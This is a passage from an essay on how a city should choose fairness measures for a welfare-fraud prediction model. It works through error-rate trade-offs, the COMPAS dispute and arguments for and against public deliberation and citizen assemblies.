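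The objection to going further is that a simulated person cannot agree or refuse. Habermas wanted an actual discussion because outsiders are poor judges of what others would accept, and a model trained on other people's words is also an outsider. This counts against a possible defense of simulation, that deliberation requires only reasons people *could* accept, which an accurate enough model could predict. Prediction is also hardest when someone changes her mind, which is when deliberation matters most. Hillary Moralez came to the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county's use of AI altogether and left thinking that it could help with translation. Even a perfect forecast could not have replaced her vote, because she can object if the council ignores her and has to live in the county afterwards.

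The proposal about county jobs, which opposed replacing whole departments with AI, failed with 23 supporters. Eleven of the 40 people selected were missing by the end. If the organisers had filled those seats with AI simulations, the proposal would have needed 32 votes out of 40, and nine simulated votes added to the 23 real ones would have passed it. The council would then have received a strong recommendation that depended on votes cast by AI.

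## What the three purposes imply for fairness

A model with an acceptable overall error rate can still make errors much more often for one group than for another, so the error limits that Snohomish's assembly debated don't determine who is affected by the mistakes. A city that equalizes one kind of error across groups may also create a gap between them in another kind.

### Two groups of applicants

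In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 people have committed fraud, and in group B, 200 have. These rates are far higher than in the invented city, to keep the arithmetic simple. In each group, a model correctly flags 80 percent of the people who committed fraud and wrongly flags 20 percent of those who didn't.

Despite this apparently equal treatment, people in B could complain that the city investigates them on weaker evidence. In A, the model flags 400 fraudsters and 100 honest people, so 80 percent of those it flags are fraudsters. In B, it flags 160 fraudsters and 160 honest people, so only half are.

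Suppose the city finds better data on B, so that 80 percent of the model's flags there are correct and it still catches 160 frauds. The number of honest people it flags in B falls from 160 to 40, or 5 percent of the honest people there. Nobody in A is worse off, but an honest person in A is now four times as likely to face a needless investigation as an honest person in B.

The city could remove that gap too by investigating only a random quarter of the people the model flags in A, but it would then miss most of the fraud in A.

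| What the city makes equal | Honest people investigated | Share of investigations that find fraud | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful investigations and fraud caught | A: 100 (20%); B: 160 (20%) | A: 80%; B: 50% | A: 400 (80%); B: 160 (80%) |
| Precision and fraud caught | A: 100 (20%); B: 40 (5%) | A: 80%; B: 80% | A: 400 (80%); B: 160 (80%) |
| Precision and wrongful investigations | A: 25 (5%); B: 40 (5%) | A: 80%; B: 80% | A: 100 (20%); B: 160 (80%) |

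Precision here means the share of flagged people who really committed fraud. Each row equalises two columns and fails on the remaining one, and better programming can't fix that. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with a single equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of honest people whom the model wrongly flags, *p* is the share of the group that committed fraud, PPV is the precision, and FNR is the share of fraud that the model misses. With 80 percent precision and 20 percent of fraud missed, the FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent for A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5 percent for B. The results differ only because *p* differs. So if two groups commit fraud at different rates, a model that catches some fraud and flags some honest people can't have the same precision, FPR and FNR for both groups.

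*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, using three conditions. A score must mean the same thing in both groups, so that in each group 30 percent of people with a score of 0.3 turn out to be fraudsters. Honest people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must fraudsters. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of fraud, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also covers human judgement. If the city scrapped its model, its caseworkers would face the same conflict but would have no table showing it.

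This conflict explains the long dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. In those records, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Her equation implies that, with these rates, a tool that had the same precision for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders in each would wrongly flag black defendants at about 1.6 times the white rate.

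### Wong's argument for public deliberation

Chouldechova remarks that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, builds a political argument on the conflict between measures. Together with a related argument by Reuben Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, it runs roughly as follows:

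1. Popular fairness measures conflict when groups differ in how often they do what the model predicts.
2. Each measure suits some people's interests better than others', so choosing one is a choice between values.
3. Reasonable people disagree about that choice, and no agreed principle settles it.
4. Anyone who exercises power over people owes them a justification on grounds they could accept.
5. The choice should therefore come from public deliberation, in which affected people give and hear reasons.

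Binns provides most of the support for the duty to justify. He imagines a bank that refuses a loan and explains how its scoring system works. If the explanation only has to meet the bank's own standards, it is a formality. But if it only has to meet the applicant's, one person with unusual beliefs can block even a careful and accurate system. Binns's solution is public reason, the idea that rules must be justified by principles that all reasonable members of a society could share. This also rules out some complaints, such as one from a tenant who used to benefit from landlords' religious bias and objects when a scoring system stops favouring him.

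Wong takes his procedure from health care, where Norman Daniels and James Sabin asked how an insurer or health authority can legitimately refuse to pay for treatments that patients reasonably want. Applied to the fraud model, the procedure sets four conditions. The city must publish its fairness measure and its reasons, and Wong adds that it must explain in ordinary language who gains and who loses. The reasons must be ones that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. People must be able to challenge the decision, and the city must revise it when new evidence appears. Public regulation must ensure that the other three conditions are met.

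Wong also considers a stricter rule about reasons, under which the city would choose the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. In the example, an honest person in A has a one-in-five chance of being investigated in the table's first two rows and a one-in-twenty chance in the last. The last row costs each taxpayer only a little, so the rule seems to favour it. But if the money comes out of the benefits budget, a family the city can no longer afford to help also has a strong complaint. Wong accepts that the rule can't decide between competing claims. It mainly keeps the city from dismissing a person's claim for the sake of overall efficiency.

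### How much the mathematics settles

The proofs are sound, but a conflict between two measures matters only if people have a good reason to want both. Suppose the city checked one applicant in five at random. It would investigate the same share of honest people in A and B and catch the same share of fraud, but half of its checks in A would find fraud, compared with a fifth in B. Random checks therefore fail the precision test, though few people would call them discriminatory. Unequal precision looks worse when a model singles people out, because being flagged then implies an accusation.

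The city can also lower the stakes without choosing a different measure. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that the field should reform its methods, partly because mathematical evaluations of fairness often differ greatly from an algorithm's effects in the world. In Chouldechova's analysis of penalties, when flagged people receive a heavier penalty, the gap in average penalty between honest people in two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in how often the model flags them. Suppose an investigation delays a payment by 28 days, and the model wrongly flags 20 percent of honest people in A and 5 percent in B. Honest people in A then wait an extra 28 × 0.15 = 4.2 days on average. If the city kept paying people during investigations and the delay fell to two days, the gap would be 0.3 days.

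This favors a public debate about the whole system over one about error rates alone. Participants who could discuss only the table's three rows would miss the cheapest improvement.

### Whose interests, and how much disagreement

The claim that a fairness measure takes sides is broadly right. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) apply it to COMPAS in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, where they point out that officials may care more about accuracy while defendants care more about wrongful high-risk ratings. They conclude that there is no single public for a designer to consult. They would first bring the competing interests into the open and then have people discuss them, rather than search for the right measure or count votes. For example, participants might write a policy proposal together to show that they had understood one another. Shen and colleagues don't think the discussion has to end in consensus.

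They also argue that publics form around issues. An applicant in A may think that her investigation was bad luck until someone shows her that honest people in A are four times as likely to be investigated as those in B. This is a good reason to publish error rates by group before any meeting. However, their paper proposes an approach without testing it, and people's real interests are more mixed than those in its example. An honest applicant also pays taxes, and may want strict checks because fraud harms the reputation of all claimants.

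It is clear that people disagree about fairness, but less clear what they disagree about. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports a survey of 329 people on which facts an algorithm may use to advise on bail. People across the political spectrum ranked the facts by fairness in much the same order, but left-leaning respondents thought it less fair to use an algorithm at all, whichever facts it used. If this holds for welfare, the city may find it relatively easy to agree on which facts a model should use and hard to agree on whether to have one.

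*Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) adds that beliefs about fairness vary with demographic traits. Computer scientists are demographically unusual, so their choices may differ from the general population's. The study also surveyed students in two computer science classes before and after an hour of lecture and discussion. It suggests that consensus may be hard to reach.

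People sometimes seem to disagree only because they are confused about the question, as in the child-welfare interviews. Wong assumes that people with justifiable views will keep disagreeing, and says that technical work would be enough if they didn't. The city can check this assumption cheaply by explaining the table to a few dozen people and asking which row they would choose and why. If nearly all of them choose the same row for the same reasons, the city may not need an assembly on that question.

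### Whether the law has already decided

A legislature may have made the choice before the city's engineers start work. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the law sometimes requires equal shares of each group to receive a result, and Chouldechova gives employment and university admissions as settings where this may apply. A public meeting can't override a legal prohibition, and a good chair would tell participants so at the start.

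Wong thinks discrimination law is not enough, because algorithms can disadvantage groups that the law doesn't protect, such as people who have recently moved house, and because legislation changes slowly. Binns adds that lawmakers can't foresee how each system will develop, and that an organisation may discover a violation only when it has to explain its system. He sees public justification as a complement to the law.

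Wielinga and Buijsman argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024) that a law authorises only what it addresses. A parliament that requires AI-generated text to carry a watermark has not decided that companies may replace translators with AI. Similarly, a law against ethnic discrimination rules out some versions of the fraud model but probably leaves the public to choose among several legal ones that make different errors.

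### Whether an elected council is enough

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that broad participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it leads to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong remedy for algorithmic injustice. He would rather make public administration more democratic.

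Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, explain Himmelreich's point about legitimacy. Participation needs a strong justification because it is expensive and slow and may produce worse decisions. Coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a shared cooperative system could justify it. Himmelreich thinks that AI adds none of these, because any coercion comes from the courts or agencies that use it. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI in medicine, finance and justice, and that this is a form of coercion. That is a very broad use of the word, since it would also cover electricity pylons, which people can't opt out of either.

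The fraud model doesn't need this reply, because an investigation is plainly coercive whether or not software picks the addresses. The important question is whether existing institutions control it. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often developed such systems within their own authority. A council can't legitimize a choice it doesn't know about, and Amsterdam's council heard of the pilot very late.

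That calls for telling the council, which is a much smaller remedy than an assembly. The city could put the table of errors on the council's agenda and make councillors vote on it. Voters could then hold them to account at the next election, and no one would have to give up three weekends. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* prefers indirect democratic oversight for similar reasons, since direct participation could be costly and would burden citizens. By contrast, *Democratizing AI in public administration* (2025) calls for "maximum feasible participation" because AI in government has deepened inequality, particularly among vulnerable people. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, though they grant that it may have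 drawbacks.

Himmelreich is right that the final decision should stay with people whom voters can remove. But councillors may know very little about what an investigation does to a family, and they lose few votes by ignoring applicants, who are only 2 percent of the invented city's residents. An assembly that hears from applicants and publishes its reasons would reduce both problems. It would inform the council's decision and make it awkward to ignore applicants, while the council would keep its legal authority.

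### When the majority doesn't bear the errors

Voting among affected people doesn't remove the danger. Suppose the city has already improved its data on B and now wrongly flags 5 percent of honest applicants in B and 20 percent in A. It can afford to improve its data on one group next, and asks the honest applicants to choose which. If they all vote to reduce their own risk, B wins by 800 votes to 500, although A's risk is four times as high.

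Wielinga and Buijsman therefore don't think majority voting is enough. Drawing on Iris Marion Young, they want secure representation for disadvantaged groups and evidence that decision-makers took those groups' views seriously. Wong also objects to voting, because people whose preferences are merely added up never have to answer one another. If B's applicants had to tell A's why reducing a 5 percent risk further should come before reducing a 20 percent risk, some might be embarrassed into changing their minds.

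Discussion doesn't guarantee a minority fair treatment, so no meeting should be able to remove protections such as a right to see the evidence and a right to appeal. The city could also cap every group's wrongful investigation rate before anyone votes on how to share out improvements.

### What companies owe

A company doesn't govern its customers, and Binns accepts that elected governments should meet stricter standards than companies. But companies still often have to justify themselves by principles the public can accept. Wong's health-care model applies to private insurers as well as public authorities, and he relies on regulators to enforce it.

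How much a company owes probably depends on how easily people can go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes a music service's recommendations can cancel her subscription, but a borrower whom every bank rejects using the same credit score is in much the same position as a benefit applicant, who also has nowhere else to go. It makes more sense for the regulator to organize deliberation on fair lending than for 30 banks to hold an assembly each, since every bank would have an interest in the answer. The regulator could then set limits for the whole industry and require each bank to publish its measures, give reasons and hear appeals.

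### From a duty to justify to a meeting

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Binns asks that reasonable people be *able* to accept a justification, and he doesn't specify a procedure. A thoughtful official could write such a justification alone after reading a set of interviews. To justify holding a meeting, Wong needs the further claim that people who exchange reasons learn things, and show one another respect, in ways that an official's memo can't match.

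Wielinga and Buijsman offer some evidence from an experiment in which Lee and Kusbit, who also worked on WeBuildAI, and three colleagues let an algorithm divide goods among the members of a group. People did not think the division fairer when they were told how the algorithm worked, but they did when their group could discuss and change the division, even though 80 percent of groups left it as it was. Perhaps people valued being heard, or perhaps, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, they had tried the alternatives and seen that none was better. Either way, the experiment measured how fair people thought the result was, and a city could make an unjust model seem fair by holding a pleasant meeting about it.

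There is therefore a good case for deliberation when people's interests conflict, the law leaves a choice open and the decision-maker can use force. The case is much weaker for the many fairness questions that are about facts or design.

### Which question suits which method

| Fairness question | Purpose | Suitable method | What the method leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a needless investigation do to a family? | Input-gathering | Private interviews | How much harm is acceptable |
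| What do people mean by fair treatment? | Input-gathering | Interviews, with focus groups to widen the range | Which meaning should prevail |
| How can the city measure those ideas? | Co-design | Workshops with applicants, caseworkers and a statistician | Whether people outside the workshop accept the measure |
| How should an appeal work? | Co-design | Workshops with people who have appealed and staff who hear appeals | Who has the last word |
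| Who should bear which errors? | Political deliberation | A panel with reserved seats, or a well-supported open meeting | The exact score at the cut-off |
| Should the city score applicants at all? | Political deliberation | The same, before the city buys or builds anything | Whether the law allows it |
| Does the model meet the agreed standard? | None of the three | Independent testing | Whether the standard is right |

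Interviews can expose mislabelled records, which no fairness measure can detect. Every figure in the worked example assumes that the city knows who committed fraud. If 300 of the 500 recorded frauds in A were honest mistakes that past investigators had labelled as fraud, and the model flagged these people as often as the real fraudsters, it would flag 160 real fraudsters and 340 honest people in A. It would therefore flag 43 percent of A's 800 honest applicants, rather than the 20 percent shown in the city's table. A few conversations with people who lost benefits over a misread form might reveal the mislabelling.

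Co-design turns such discoveries into something the city can check. If interviewees say that repeated investigations wear them down, a workshop could propose counting how many honest people the city investigates twice in a year. People without training have already written criteria of this sort for the credit model. The workshop could also design an appeal form where people can report that the city misunderstood an answer, so that successful appeals help correct the records.

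Opinion surveys count as input-gathering, however many people answer them. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018) treats public attitudes to fairness definitions as useful input to a conversation between technologists and ethicists. The public doesn't take part in that conversation, which is acceptable for a research project but would be strange for a city that wanted its decisions to carry its residents' authority.

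### Misusing interviews and assemblies

Suppose the invented city interviews 12 applicants, and nine prefer equal rates of wrongful investigation. The city then announces that applicants support its fairness measure.

The sample is far too small for that. Even if the city had drawn the 12 at random, nine out of 12 would be consistent with support anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent among all applicants. A bigger sample would fix this, but there is a more serious problem. Nobody asked the interviewees to weigh their preferences against the interests of taxpayers or of applicants in another group. With ten thousand such interviews, the city would know applicants' opinions very well but still would not have public approval.

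The city would also discard the most useful part of its interviews. One of the three who disagreed might have explained that she doesn't mind an investigation but can't survive a month without payment. That remark could lead the city to continue payments during investigations, which would help honest people whichever measure it chose.

The opposite mistake is to ask an assembly for a principle and expect to derive the threshold from it. An assembly could pass "No group should bear an unfair share of the errors" with 95 percent support, but supporters of every row in the table could claim to be following it. The data team would then choose the row itself and attribute the choice to the assembly.

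Adding a number helps less than one might expect, because the limit can be applied in two ways. Suppose the assembly decides that the city may carry out at most five needless investigations for each fraud it finds. In the invented city, flagging 2,000 people instead of 1,000 stays within that limit overall, with 1,600 needless investigations for 400 frauds, or four for each. But the second thousand flags find only 100 more frauds and lead to 900 more needless investigations, or nine for each. If the limit applies to each expansion of the checks, this one far exceeds it. The assembly probably never considered the difference, because nobody had shown it two thresholds side by side.

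The city should bring the assembly three or four tested options, with their effects given as numbers of people, and ask it to choose one and give reasons. It shouldn't ask for a score such as 0.56, because the same score may select different people after the next retraining. A limit such as "no more than 700 needless investigations a year, and no group's rate above 10 percent" remains meaningful when the model changes.

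### A sequence that combines the methods

The methods depend on one another's results, so their order matters. For the fraud model, a reasonable sequence would be:

1. The council publishes the problem, its legal limits and the options, including random checks and a clearer form. It promises a written reply to whatever the public recommends, and buys nothing yet.
2. An outside interviewer speaks privately to about 30 people, including some whom investigators cleared and some caseworkers. Interviewees check the summary before the city publishes it.
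3. A panel drawn by lot, with reserved seats for people who have been through an investigation, discusses whether the city should score applicants at all. An open session lets anyone put evidence and arguments to it. The council then votes.
4. If the council approves further work, applicants, caseworkers and a statistician design the measures, letters and appeals. They test several versions of the model on old cases and describe each version's errors in plain numbers.
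5. The panel meets again to recommend who should bear which errors. Applicants with reserved seats meet separately beforehand. The council decides and answers the panel's reasons, including those of the minority.
6. The city runs a limited pilot, publishes errors and appeals by group, and recalls the panel if any figure passes a limit agreed in advance.

Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim suggest asking whether to build before asking how. Downes, in *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, quotes their view that society has to be able to ask "Should we even use weak AI in this domain at all?" before it can hold anyone properly accountable. The panel may well answer no. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* counts rejecting unwanted proposals among the useful results of participation, and a refusal at this stage would save the city the cost of a model.

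### What it would cost

Snohomish paid $500 per person for about 40 hours. If the city paid the same, a panel of 40 would cost $20,000, and 12 people who each spent 20 hours in workshops would cost another $3,000. The Dutch brain-surgery researchers needed about 18 hours of work per interviewee, so 30 interviews might take 550 hours. Facilitators, experts, childcare and the statistician would add a good deal to the cost, and the whole sequence would probably take most of a year.

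No city could do this for every program it buys. Even people who reject Himmelreich's conclusion could sensibly use his conditions for when participation is worthwhile to choose which programs get the full sequence. A system that helps the city use force, or that shapes people's lives in ways they can't avoid, would get it. For software that sorts the city's incoming mail, a public notice and a way to complain could be enough.

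Participation also places demands on participants, and Himmelreich points out that the most marginalised people lack the time, money and connections it requires. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and involving them mainly in governance decisions, since design work demands more labour and may mostly benefit the system's owner. They admit that some people on benefits can't take part because they are too ill to work. The interviewer may have to visit these people, and someone they trust may have to speak for them at the panel.

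### Where the sequence could fail

Whoever writes the options in step 4 has a lot of power. If all the tested versions flag at least 1,000 people, the panel can't choose one that flags only 500. Letting panel members ask for one more version before they decide would help, though the team would need time to build it.

Monitoring small groups is also difficult. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard fairness measures often raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Suppose the pilot includes 25 honest single fathers and the model flags eight of them, or 32 percent, compared with its usual 20 percent. Chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in nine. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and show when there is too little data to tell. With so few fathers, the city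 would have to admit that it doesn't know whether the model treats them fairly, and decide whether to keep using it on them while it finds out.

The model can change before the process is over. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024), in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, name AI's opacity, its changeability and the resources it requires as obstacles to civic engagement. If a vendor updates its software every three months, the version the panel examined could be replaced before the council replies. The contract would have to forbid changes that push any group's errors past the agreed limits, and the city would need staff who can check for such changes.

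The council might also accept the panel's limits and then learn that no version of the model can meet them. It should decide beforehand that the model stays switched off in that case. Otherwise its staff are likely to ask for more time, as Amsterdam's did, and people who have already spent a year on the project will push to relax the limits.
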